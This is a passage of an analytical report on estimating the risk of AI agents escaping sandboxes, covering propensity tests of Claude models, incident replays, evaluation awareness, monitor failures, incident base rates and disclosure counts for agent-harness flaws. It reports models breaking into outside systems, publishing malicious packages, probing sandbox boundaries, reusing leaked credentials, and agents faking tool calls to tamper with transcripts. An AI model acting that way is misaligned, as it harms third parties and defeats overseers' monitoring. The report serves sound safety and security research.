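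In September, Anthropic published two broader tests that it had built after its incidents. An AI auditor created a simulated environment and played the other parts in it. One test recreated the hacking exercise behind the incidents, with a realistic simulated internet and no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside company's system. The other test used tasks in software engineering, data work and system operations that a model could finish only by probing or crossing a sandbox boundary.

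| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate of attempted escape in Anthropic's chart, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox. The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in the coding tasks but did serious harm in a third of the hacking runs, while Sonnet 4.6 had a middling rate of harm. Propensity therefore seems to depend more on the kind of task than on a fixed trait of the model, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of how the model will behave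 on another.

The zero for Mythos 5.1 also doesn't establish that its true rate is zero. If a model makes no attempts in 100 runs, for example, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That rate would be negligible in a benchmark, but it would produce many attempts over millions of runs.

A third scenario was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic made the flaws easy to exploit in order to test willingness rather than hacking skill. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. This result supports Anthropic's suspicion that rewarding models for cheating during training makes them more willing to cross boundaries later. It does not establish what caused the real attack, because Anthropic did not test OpenAI's research model.

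### How much the situation matters

Anthropic also replayed its real incidents with different models, giving each one the transcript up to a point just before the harm and sampling the next step. Opus 5 always declined to continue from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing a malicious package, but almost never declined at a similar point in the research model's transcript. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in roughly 75% to 85% of samples across three transcripts. These figures cover only a single step, which follows a history of actions the tested model did not choose.

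Timing also had a large effect. When researchers added a message reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. If the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A test that states the rules right before the model has a chance to break them would therefore make the model look more obedient than it is likely to be hours into a job.

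The tests also push the rates up by using an auditor that tries to draw out bad behaviour and tasks that have no legitimate solution. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use and asks readers to treat the absolute rates with caution. It considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. That is less reassuring about attempts to leave a sandbox, because several models often made them in coding tasks that involved no hacking.

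AISI's July 2026 exercise allows a rough comparison with behaviour outside a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%), far below the 82% in Anthropic's hacking scenario. The two counts use different definitions and tasks, and AISI had no auditor trying to provoke the model, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one cause, but it is consistent with Anthropic's warning that its simulated rates are probably too high.

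AISI describes an unprompted attempt in another evaluation, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of such cheating as lower bounds, because the monitor that detects it may miss some cases.

A product's harness could also block some attempts. Anthropic ran its incident transcripts through the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which the evaluations had not used. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that transcript looked like a normal exercise and the classifier was instructed to allow those. After a denial, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. A propensity measured without such controls is a reasonable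 input for an estimate, but it is not the rate at which customers will see escapes.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. It matters more in tests of propensity than in tests of ability, because a model might behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. In an ability test the model already knows the aim, although a misaligned model that recognised the test could hide its skill.

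Models now commonly recognize that they may be in an evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, up from 32% for Opus 5. The AISI and Anthropic figures are compatible because AISI counted cases in which the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases in which awareness shaped a choice.

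Even the 43% does not measure the direction of the effect. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 too low. A model that thinks the people and computers around it are fake may behave worse because it expects to hurt nobody, so the rate of harm in a simulation would overstate the real rate. Cheema fairly criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change, so readers cannot tell whether to adjust the 3.1% up or down.

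There is some evidence for the second effect. In every run of the simulated hacking exercise where a model did severe harm, it believed that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty that the model really was in a simulation. Some of the apparent recklessness may come from the model correctly recognizing that an unconvincing environment was fake.

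A model's belief that it is in a simulation is not a good reason to discount the harmful runs, because Mythos 5 also held that belief during the PyPI incident, when the systems were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's simulated versions of its own incident, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, and the real incidents support this recommendation.

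The improvement in newer models is harder to interpret. Anthropic thinks changes to its training environments are responsible, and it has some evidence that adding alignment training reduces the biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of training or because they notice that they are being evaluated, though both could be true. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 concluded that the environment was fake more often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did, and it was also more likely to do harm after reaching that conclusion. This supports the training explanation, but only to the extent that the models' written reasoning reflects what they had recognised.

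If a model is deliberately hiding its aims, the first effect is the more worrying one. Such a model would have good reason to stay in a weakened sandbox that looked like bait, so its low score would be evidence of caution rather than safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common, and models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes. Low propensity figures are therefore more useful for assessing careless models, like those in the known incidents, than the deceptive models that containment is meant to guard against.

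Evidence from real work avoids part of the problem, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers monitoring during training and internal use as well as fixed tests, and discusses how evaluation awareness limits those tests. But monitors can fail to recognise misbehaviour. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 incident through one of its monitors, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

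## From a list of flaws to a base rate

An estimate of escape risk needs a probability that a way out exists. Published flaws are the main public evidence on that, but a list of them gives only a count. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, an analysis for the security company Safety, found that 347 of the 1,352 advisories for Python packages in the first half of 2026 concerned AI software. An operator can't work out from this how likely an agent it starts tomorrow is to have a way out of its sandbox, just as a household can't work out its risk of burglary from the national total alone.

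### Events, exposure and the reference class

To turn a count into a base rate, an analyst has to define the event precisely enough that two people would count the same total. The analyst also has to measure exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for the event to occur, and choose a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the new one that their rate should apply to it.

The rate from AISI's July exercise depends heavily on which event is counted. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's summary, which reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 8.2% of runs. There were about 16 such actions per 100 runs, but this isn't a percentage of runs, because one run can contain several actions. The rate of successful attacks is zero, since AISI's technical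 paper, which Willison quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful. The exposure is also slightly unclear, because the summary refers to one challenge and the paper to two.

Runs are also a poor unit of exposure when they differ greatly in length. According to Anthropic, the seven runs in its four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model made about 1,800 attempts on its intended target before it found the real company. The research model began looking elsewhere only after its target machine had shut down automatically at 24 hours. A short exercise would have ended before either point. Hours of work would be a better measure for those two cases, but not for Mythos 5, which was online within about 30 actions.

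### Candidate rates

| Rate | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws per product-year | How many new flaws a product's users should expect to hear about | How long each flaw was there, and whether an agent could use it |
| Share of tested products with a flaw | The chance that a skilled search of a similar product would find something | Whether a confined model would find it too |
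| Incidents per run | How often runs of a certain kind end in an incident | Which of the runs had a way out |
| Incidents per run with a way out | What models do once they can leave | How often a way out exists |

A product-year is one product in use for one year. Converting flaws per product-year into the probability that a flaw is present also requires knowing how long each flaw lasts. Suppose a harness acquires four usable flaws a year and each remains for six months before the operator installs a fix. Multiplying four flaws a year by half a year gives an average of two flaws present at any moment. If the flaws arise independently, the chance that at least one is present is about 86%.

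Advisories usually give a rough estimate of the first number and no information about the second. Shifat and colleagues cite earlier research on Python packages, in which vulnerabilities often took more than three years to be discovered. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are all younger than that, so if their flaws are discovered equally slowly, many have yet to be found.

The share of tested products with a flaw is easier to obtain. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* mentions an audit of nearly 4,000 skills, which are add-ons for agents, on a marketplace called ClawHub. More than a third had at least one security flaw, and 13.4% had a critical one. The article also cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection. That 100% figure doesn't show how many flaws each agent has, and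 it partly reflects how hard the researchers looked, since a long enough search will find a flaw in almost any large program.

The rate of incidents per run comes closest to what an operator wants to know. It depends on how likely it is that a way out exists, that the model tries it, and that the attempt succeeds. This also makes a low rate hard to interpret, because it could result from secure environments or well-behaved models.

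### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's July review is one of the few public sources that give both the number of incidents and the number of runs. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000.

With only three incidents, chance could easily have made the count one or six. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If the true expected count were 0.62, three or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both expected counts by 141,006 runs gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs.

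If the same assumptions hold, a laboratory that changes nothing should expect an average of 2.13 incidents in another 100,000 runs. The chance of none is e^(−2.13), or about 12%, so the chance of at least one is about 88%. At the ends of the interval, the chance of at least one is 36% or 99.8%.

The estimated rate depends more on which transcripts are counted as exposure than on chance variation in the number of incidents. When Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, it found four incidents, or 0.0008 per 100,000. That is about 2,600 times lower than the first rate, although three of the four incidents appear in both counts. The wider search included training, evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs from subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts), and much of that material offered little opportunity for this kind of incident. Dividing by the 9.2 million transcripts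 that an initial scan had flagged, mainly for signs of internet access, gives 0.04 per 100,000.

All of these rates are calculated correctly. For someone about to run hacking exercises, the 2.1 figure is the best starting point because its denominator most resembles those exercises. The figure from 481 million transcripts suits a question about everything a laboratory's models do, but it would be badly misleading as an estimate of the risk of one hacking exercise.

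### Runs that share a way out

The Poisson calculation assumes that runs are independent, but in Anthropic's data they clearly are not. Four of the six runs behind the original three incidents used the one exercise whose fictional target shared a real company's name. Counting runs instead of incidents would give a rate of 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval of 1.6 to 9.3. That interval is narrower relative to the rate, but the extra precision is false because three of the runs repeated a mistake that the exercise had already made likely.

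The incidents aren't independent either. One supplier built all the exercises, and the early version of Opus 4.6 got online by the same route as the research model. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the attacks to "a few interactions" in which internet access was unintentionally available. If a single misunderstanding left all of these networks open, Anthropic's data contain something closer to one event than three, and the right exposure would be the number of environments or suppliers, not the number of runs. The Poisson interval for a single event runs from 0.03 to 5.6, which is too wide to be of much use.

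An invented example shows how this changes the forecast. Suppose that one environment in 1,000 has an open network, that each environment hosts 100 runs, and that 2.1% of the runs in an open environment end in an incident. The average is still 2.1 per 100,000, but over 100,000 runs in 1,000 such environments, the chance of at least one incident falls from 88% to about 59%, mainly because there is a 37% chance that none of the networks is open. For somebody whose network is open, the chance of an incident within their 100 runs is 88%, compared with the roughly 0.2% they would expect from the average.

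The real rate in an open environment may be higher than the 2.1% in this example. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because it believed Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but it has not said how many actually had an open network. AISI's exercise is a partial substitute because every run had internet access. Unsanctioned action occurred in 8.2% of its runs, about 1,900 times the share of Anthropic's runs that ended in a break-in.

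The comparison isn't like for like, because AISI had deliberately disabled some safety filters as well as opening the network, and it counted attempts that failed. The rate also depends heavily on the model. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, or 21% of its own 43, while the other models accounted for one in 79, or 1.3%. Even that lower rate is about 300 times Anthropic's average, so the average is a very poor guide to an environment with a vulnerability.

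Runs can also influence one another directly, as METR (2026) found with the message board in the Hugging Face attack. This can happen without a message board, and between agents from different laboratories. OpenAI reports that in AISI's exercise GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another laboratory's agent had left where anyone could find it. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model came across accounts on the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. Once one run has gone wrong, others become more likely to go wrong, and a statistical model that treats runs as independent can't represent that.

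A similar problem arises within a single run. When Anthropic replayed the research model from the point where it had originally stopped attacking, the model stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5% of replays. It would have about a 94% chance of stopping within 500 actions if each stretch of 10 were an independent chance to stop, but it might never stop if its decisions were strongly correlated. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth. It also found that models tend to continue whatever they are already doing, which suggests correlation, so harm could continue for much longer than it would if the chances were independent.

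For an operator, the main consequence is that repeating an exercise 1,000 times in one environment is weak evidence about the next environment. The operator would learn more by checking each environment's network once, before any agent starts. Anthropic lists validating every internet access path in advance among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

### What is missing from the record

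A vendor can confirm a flaw and pay the finder without the flaw ever appearing in a public database. This happened three times in the disclosures that the security researcher Aonan Guan named "Comment and Control". Working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan showed in 2026 that text planted on the code-hosting site GitHub could make three agents reveal credentials: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

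SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337. According to The Next Web, none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE, although Anthropic had rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10. Anthropic added to the security advice in its documentation instead. These findings therefore add nothing to a count of CVEs but three to a count of bounties. A count of one is also defensible, because Guan regards them as one pattern that worked against three products.

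The vendors had some excuse. GitHub called the problem a "known architectural limitation", and the usual disclosure process fits poorly when the fault lies in how a model reads text and no patch removes it. But users on older versions received no notice, and the fixes were partial. SecurityWeek reports that Google added protective instructions to its agent's prompt, while Anthropic removed one tool instead of limiting its agent to the tools the job required. Guan said that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle, though he had not tried to bypass the fix fully.

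CVE assignment is also inconsistent over time. Vaughan reports that Anthropic did assign a CVE, CVE-2026-54316, to a later prompt injection flaw in Claude Code that led to credential theft. A CVE count can therefore include one flaw and omit a similar one from the same vendor.

Costa found that 20% of the AI advisories had no CVE, compared with 10% of the rest. The company Safety has a reason to draw attention to this gap because it sells a database that includes flaws without a CVE, but the counts come from GitHub's public data and others can check them. Vendors' scope rules exclude further cases, including several that matter for containment, before anyone considers an advisory.

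Flaws in laboratories' private harnesses are almost entirely absent from the public record. No outside customer runs these harnesses, so no one needs an advisory. Anthropic's fourth incident involved such a flaw. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because Anthropic's evaluation harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into a third party's machine. The public knows about the faulty command only because Anthropic investigated the run and published what it found.

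Outside reviewers can fill a little of this gap, but readers learn of a private flaw through such a review only if the laboratory tells the reviewers about it and lets them publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues or to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Unnoticed incidents are harder to allow for. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought the model might have other troubling behaviours that were still undetected. At the time, nobody had discovered the January break-in by an early version of that model. METR still judged the risk of catastrophe very low, and wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. It is sensible to count that exposure as evidence, but doing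 so depends on someone recognising an incident when one occurs.

Transcripts may not settle the matter either. METR reports that OpenAI's agents researched how to tamper with their own transcripts and found a working way to fake tool calls. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would be less reassuring if its models had done the same, though Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in the four incidents.

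### What makes the counts too high

A single project can make up a large share of a dataset. PraisonAI, an agent framework, had 120 advisories in the first half of 2026, more than a third of Costa's AI total. GitHub published 38 of them on one day, June 18. The much better-known LangChain and its related packages had six between them. These counts work out to 240 advisories per product-year for PraisonAI and 12 for LangChain, but that doesn't mean PraisonAI is 20 times as dangerous.

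The difference probably reflects how closely each framework has been examined. Many of the PraisonAI advisories follow the same detailed format, so Costa attributed them to a systematic audit, though she could not tell whether AI had helped with it. All 120 advisories list a fixed version. A similar audit of another framework might find as many flaws. Until someone does one, a low count could mean either good code or little scrutiny.

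Duplicates add to the problem. PraisonAI comes as three packages, and some advisories apply to more than one of them, so adding the packages' totals gives more than 120 but counts those advisories more than once. A researcher counting flaws has to merge these entries, while an operator checking installed software needs them listed separately.

Selecting advisories by keyword brings in irrelevant ones. The 295 advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected include 35 for packages unrelated to language models. Severity also varies widely between packages. In Costa's data, 3% of the 29 advisories for the web library aiohttp were rated high or critical, compared with 83% of those for PraisonAI.

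The reports may still be accurate. Costa checked 261 advisories for the seven AI packages with the most advisories, and 96% named a fixed version. The distortion comes from which products people examine. Researchers usually choose a product that looks weak or carries a good bounty, and they rarely give conference talks about searches that find nothing. The share of tested products found to have a flaw is therefore likely to be higher than it would be if researchers put the same effort into every product.

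Incident rates are biased upward when applied to ordinary use. The models in Anthropic's incidents were instructed to attack and ran without the safeguards on its commercial models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. A company using Claude Code to repair its billing system should expect a much lower rate of break-ins.

These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different estimates. Uneven attention and duplicates distort comparisons between products the most. Missing flaws matter more when estimating whether a given harness has any way out, since one flaw is enough. For example, one undisclosed flaw in a shared package mirror could affect every agent connected to it, while another 100 advisories for PraisonAI would make no difference to a harness that doesn't use it.

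### Public coding tools and a laboratory's own harness

Most published flaws are in products that anyone can install, but the most dangerous models run first inside laboratories. The published flaws can serve as a reference class for laboratory harnesses only if those harnesses resemble the public products to some degree.

The best argument for doing so is that laboratories build on the same software as everyone else. OpenAI's research containers ran on Linux and fetched their libraries through Artifactory, a commercial product. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery contrasts the failure in Artifactory, a bought-in component, with the configuration error behind Anthropic's incidents. Other organizations have both kinds of failure too. Anthropic and OpenAI also develop Claude Code and Codex themselves, and it would be surprising if the assumptions behind those products' flaws never reached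 their internal tools. An internal harness may even be worse in one respect, because fewer outsiders have examined it.

On the other hand, the published flaws tend to be in components that a research environment may lack. Many depend on an editor that trusts project files, or on a check that decides when to ask the user. An agent running unattended in a research container usually has neither an open editor nor a user to ask. A laboratory can also cut off the network, record everything and update all its machines at once, whereas the maker of a coding tool has to wait for customers to install the fix. The known incidents support this argument. OpenAI's agents used flaws in the mirror and the Linux kernel, and the models in Irregular's exercises found an open network. None of them got out through the editor or command-check flaws that are common in disclosures about coding tools.

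The second argument is stronger on the rate. Flaws per product-year in Cursor or Codex can't be converted into the probability that a research cluster has a way out, because different parts failed in the two settings. The laboratories' rate isn't necessarily lower, though. They had the means to isolate their agents better than an ordinary developer could, but didn't use them in these cases. Anthropic concluded afterwards that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

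Public tools are a better guide to a laboratory's systems when the two share a component. A kernel flaw that lets an agent escape a customer's container is direct evidence about a laboratory's container running the same unpatched kernel. Public tools are also a fair reference class when laboratory staff use a public harness for everyday programming, as Anthropic's staff do with Claude Code.

For the rest, the natural reference class is other laboratory and supplier test environments. OpenAI's mirror and the open networks at Irregular already give part of the numerator, but the denominator is not public. Laboratories and their suppliers could provide it by publishing how many separate environments they have checked, along with how many had an unintended route out.

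## Whether flaws are being found faster, and what that shows

In the first ten months of 2026, researchers and companies published more than twice as many software flaws as in the same months of 2025. Agent harnesses are part of this rise, but nobody appears to keep a consistent count of their flaws. A rising count could mean that researchers are clearing out a limited supply of flaws, or that more people are searching a supply that is still large.

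### Dated counts for agent harnesses

The best dated record for a single harness concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands, controls a browser and exchanges messages for its owner. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 advisories dating from January 31 to April 15, 2026. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) gives a total of 602 up to May 15. Together they yield a short series:

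| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 to 28 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 to April 15 | 247 | 5.4 |
| April 16 to May 15 | About 132 | 4.4 |

The last row is the difference between the two totals, so it is only approximate.

The rate peaked in late February and then fell back to where it started. Changes in attention probably explain much of this. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit, and OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks, which made it an obvious target for researchers. Reports fall when interest fades, even if plenty of flaws remain, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean OpenClaw was running out of them.

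The mix of flaws changed too. OpenClaw's command filter accounted for 46 of the first 190 advisories (24%) but only 31 of the next 280 (11%). Researchers may have already found the easier flaws in the filter, or they may have moved on to the parts that handle connections and incoming messages, which account for just over half of all 470 advisories. The container boundary, which matters most for containment, accounts for 39 of them.

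Other counts of OpenClaw's flaws don't match this series. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that public trackers listed a little over 100 advisories in the project's first five months of popularity, while security vendors gave larger totals under different counting rules. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, found 629 in GitHub's central database on September 23. That total includes only advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed, so the small difference between it and 602 doesn't show that reports almost stopped after May.

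Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI have no public series even this good, and the wider datasets can't replace one. Shifat and colleagues collected about 23 advisories a month for 2025, and Costa collected about 58 a month for early 2026. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first dataset came from a keyword search across programming languages and the second covers only Python.

Costa's monthly figures, which are at least consistent with one another, show AI software's share of Python advisories rising from 16% in January 2026 to 34% in June. Without PraisonAI, the heavily audited framework, AI advisories still rose from 16 to 47 a month, across 20 projects. But PraisonAI had at least 38 advisories in June, so all other AI software accounted for at most about 22% of that month's total. Much of the apparent shift towards AI software therefore came from PraisonAI, and the rest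 of the growth looks more like the general rise in advisories.

Reports of flaws in agent connectors began more abruptly. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* lists 102 CVEs for MCP servers, 95 of them from 2025. The MCP standard only appeared in late 2024, so there was little to find before then.

Too few flaws have been recorded in the sandbox itself to show a trend. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counted 11 CVEs in two years across five engines that isolate code. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 over the same period. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, which run lightweight virtual machines, had two each. Three of those four could allow an escape, and all three appeared in the first five months of 2026, which may be the start of a faster rate or just a cluster. Another of the five engines, libkrun, had no CVEs, but the paper left it out of its ranking because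 there was no sign that anyone had searched it systematically.

### The rise in all CVEs

The count for all software is much larger and more consistent. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives roughly 40,000 CVEs for 2024 and 48,185 for 2025, a rise of about a fifth. The monthly number then nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, according to *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

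| What the source counts | Earlier | Later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVE records | 39,638 (January to October 2025) | 89,749 (January to October 2026) | 2.3 |
| GitHub's reviewed advisories | 3,376 to 3,693 a year (2023 to 2025) | 10,492 (2026, to September 23) | At least 2.8 |
| Python AI advisories per month, without PraisonAI | 16 (January 2026) | 47 (June 2026) | 2.9 |
| OpenClaw advisories per day | 4.3 (early February 2026) | 4.4 (early May 2026) | 1.0 |

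The rows cover different periods, so the categories can't be ranked by their ratios. But the ratios give little reason to think that flaws in agent software are appearing much faster than flaws in software generally.

The rise has been steeper than forecasters expected. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June, and the actual count had passed that by the end of October. If November and December match October, the year's total will be near 124,000, above the original interval.

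The widely repeated claim that CVEs were running 46% above forecast by April is less clear. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reports it alongside the February forecast of 59,427. But the gap was 6,420 CVEs, so the forecast must have been about 13,900 for the first four months, or roughly 42,000 a year. That fits the researcher Jerry Gamblin's lower February forecast of 43,757 (*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, 2026). Measured against 59,427, publication was roughly on schedule in April, and most of the excess over that forecast came later.

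Gamblin attributed the excess up to April almost entirely to two organisations that had greatly increased their output, and wrote that software had not suddenly become less secure. By October the rise was broader. Lbath and colleagues found it in every class of flaw and at about two-thirds of the largest organisations that issue CVEs, although six issuers still supplied two-thirds of the increase. CVEs that makers issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties such as bug bounty programmes rose 1.6-fold. The makers' access to source code and to staff who know it may partly explain the difference.

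Review capacity also affects when advisories are published. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), private vulnerability reports on its platform rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. GitHub published a record 1,560 reviewed advisories that month but still fell behind, and some advisories waited several weeks. A peak in published advisories therefore partly reflects how fast reviewers could work. GitHub continued to approve 91% to 94% of CVE requests, so poor submissions don't seem to explain the growth in reports.

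### Stock, effort and yield

The number of flaws that people report depends on how hard they search and how much each unit of searching produces:

reports = effort × yield

Yield in turn depends on the stock of flaws still in the software and on how easily the searchers can find them:

yield = ease of finding × stock

An operator worried about containment wants to know how many flaws a harness contains, but advisories show only how many have been reported. That number also depends on how hard people searched, which is rarely public, and on how easy flaws are to find, which changes with every new tool.

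Suppose researchers spend 1,000 days searching a harness for flaws in one year and report 50. The next year they spend 6,000 days and report 150. Reports have tripled, but effort has risen sixfold, so the rate has fallen from 5 flaws per 100 days of searching to 2.5.

The yield can halve even while the number of flaws in the harness grows, although it would mean that half as many flaws remained if nothing else had changed. Suppose the harness began with 400 flaws. Fixes remove 50 in the first year and 150 in the second, while new features add 100 and then 200, leaving 500. The yield could still have halved if many of the extra searchers were beginners, or if they mostly searched old files that others had already examined.

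A higher yield can just as easily be mistaken for a sign that the software has become less safe. If a new tool makes flaws three times as easy to find while fixes remove a third of them, the yield doubles even though the software is safer.

Real data rarely allow this calculation, but Lbath and colleagues come fairly close. Among CVE records that name a finder, the number of distinct finders rose 2.6 times between 2025 and 2026 and the number of records rose 2.1 times, so records per finder fell by about a fifth. The drop could reflect depletion, but it could equally reflect less experienced finders, because people who had never been credited before took 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Headcount is also a poor measure of effort, since a finder who runs a hundred agents counts as one person. Fewer than half of the 2026 records name a finder.

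For confining a model, the relevant yield is the number of flaws that the model itself can find with a given amount of effort. Human researchers might find almost nothing in a harness that a stronger model could break within hours, because the model can find the same flaws more easily.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Long before AI was used to find security flaws, researchers argued about whether finding flaws left fewer to be found. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla looked for evidence that flaws became rarer as people found them and saw no clear sign of it. Publishing a flaw helps attackers break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. He concluded that this harm may outweigh the benefit if the number of remaining flaws hardly falls and nobody else was likely to find that particular one.

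Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit its code heavily, over seven and a half years and dated each flaw to the version that introduced it. This let them separate flaws in the original code from flaws in later additions. Reports of flaws in the original code became less frequent over time, so the original code was improving, but slowly. Half of its flaws lasted at least 2.6 years.

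These findings are compatible. Years of skilled searching may deplete the flaws in a stable body of code, while depletion may be undetectable in products that keep adding new code. Agent harnesses are closer to the second case because they are young and their makers constantly add features. Several of the flaws described earlier came from the way an agent interacts with an editor or another program, so a new integration can create a flaw even if the old code doesn't change.

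*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. These flaws remained unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. In a typical year, other people found about 5.7% of them. The flaws came from one private source, whose owners had reason to prefer flaws that would last, so the rediscovery rate for ordinary flaws may well be higher.

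Little overlap between the flaws different teams find suggests that many remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by tagging some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a harness and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. The teams know of 58 between them, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. If they had only two in common, the estimated total would be 600.

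This method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Two teams using the same AI model would probably find and miss many of the same flaws, so their overlap would make the total number of flaws look smaller than it is.

AI may be making such overlaps more common. Lbath and colleagues write that in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, within six weeks of one another, and that attackers tried to exploit it before its planned disclosure. Linux's developers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. If others can find a flaw within weeks, Rescorla's argument against looking for it is weaker, because not looking no longer keeps the flaw secret.

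### What AI has changed about the search

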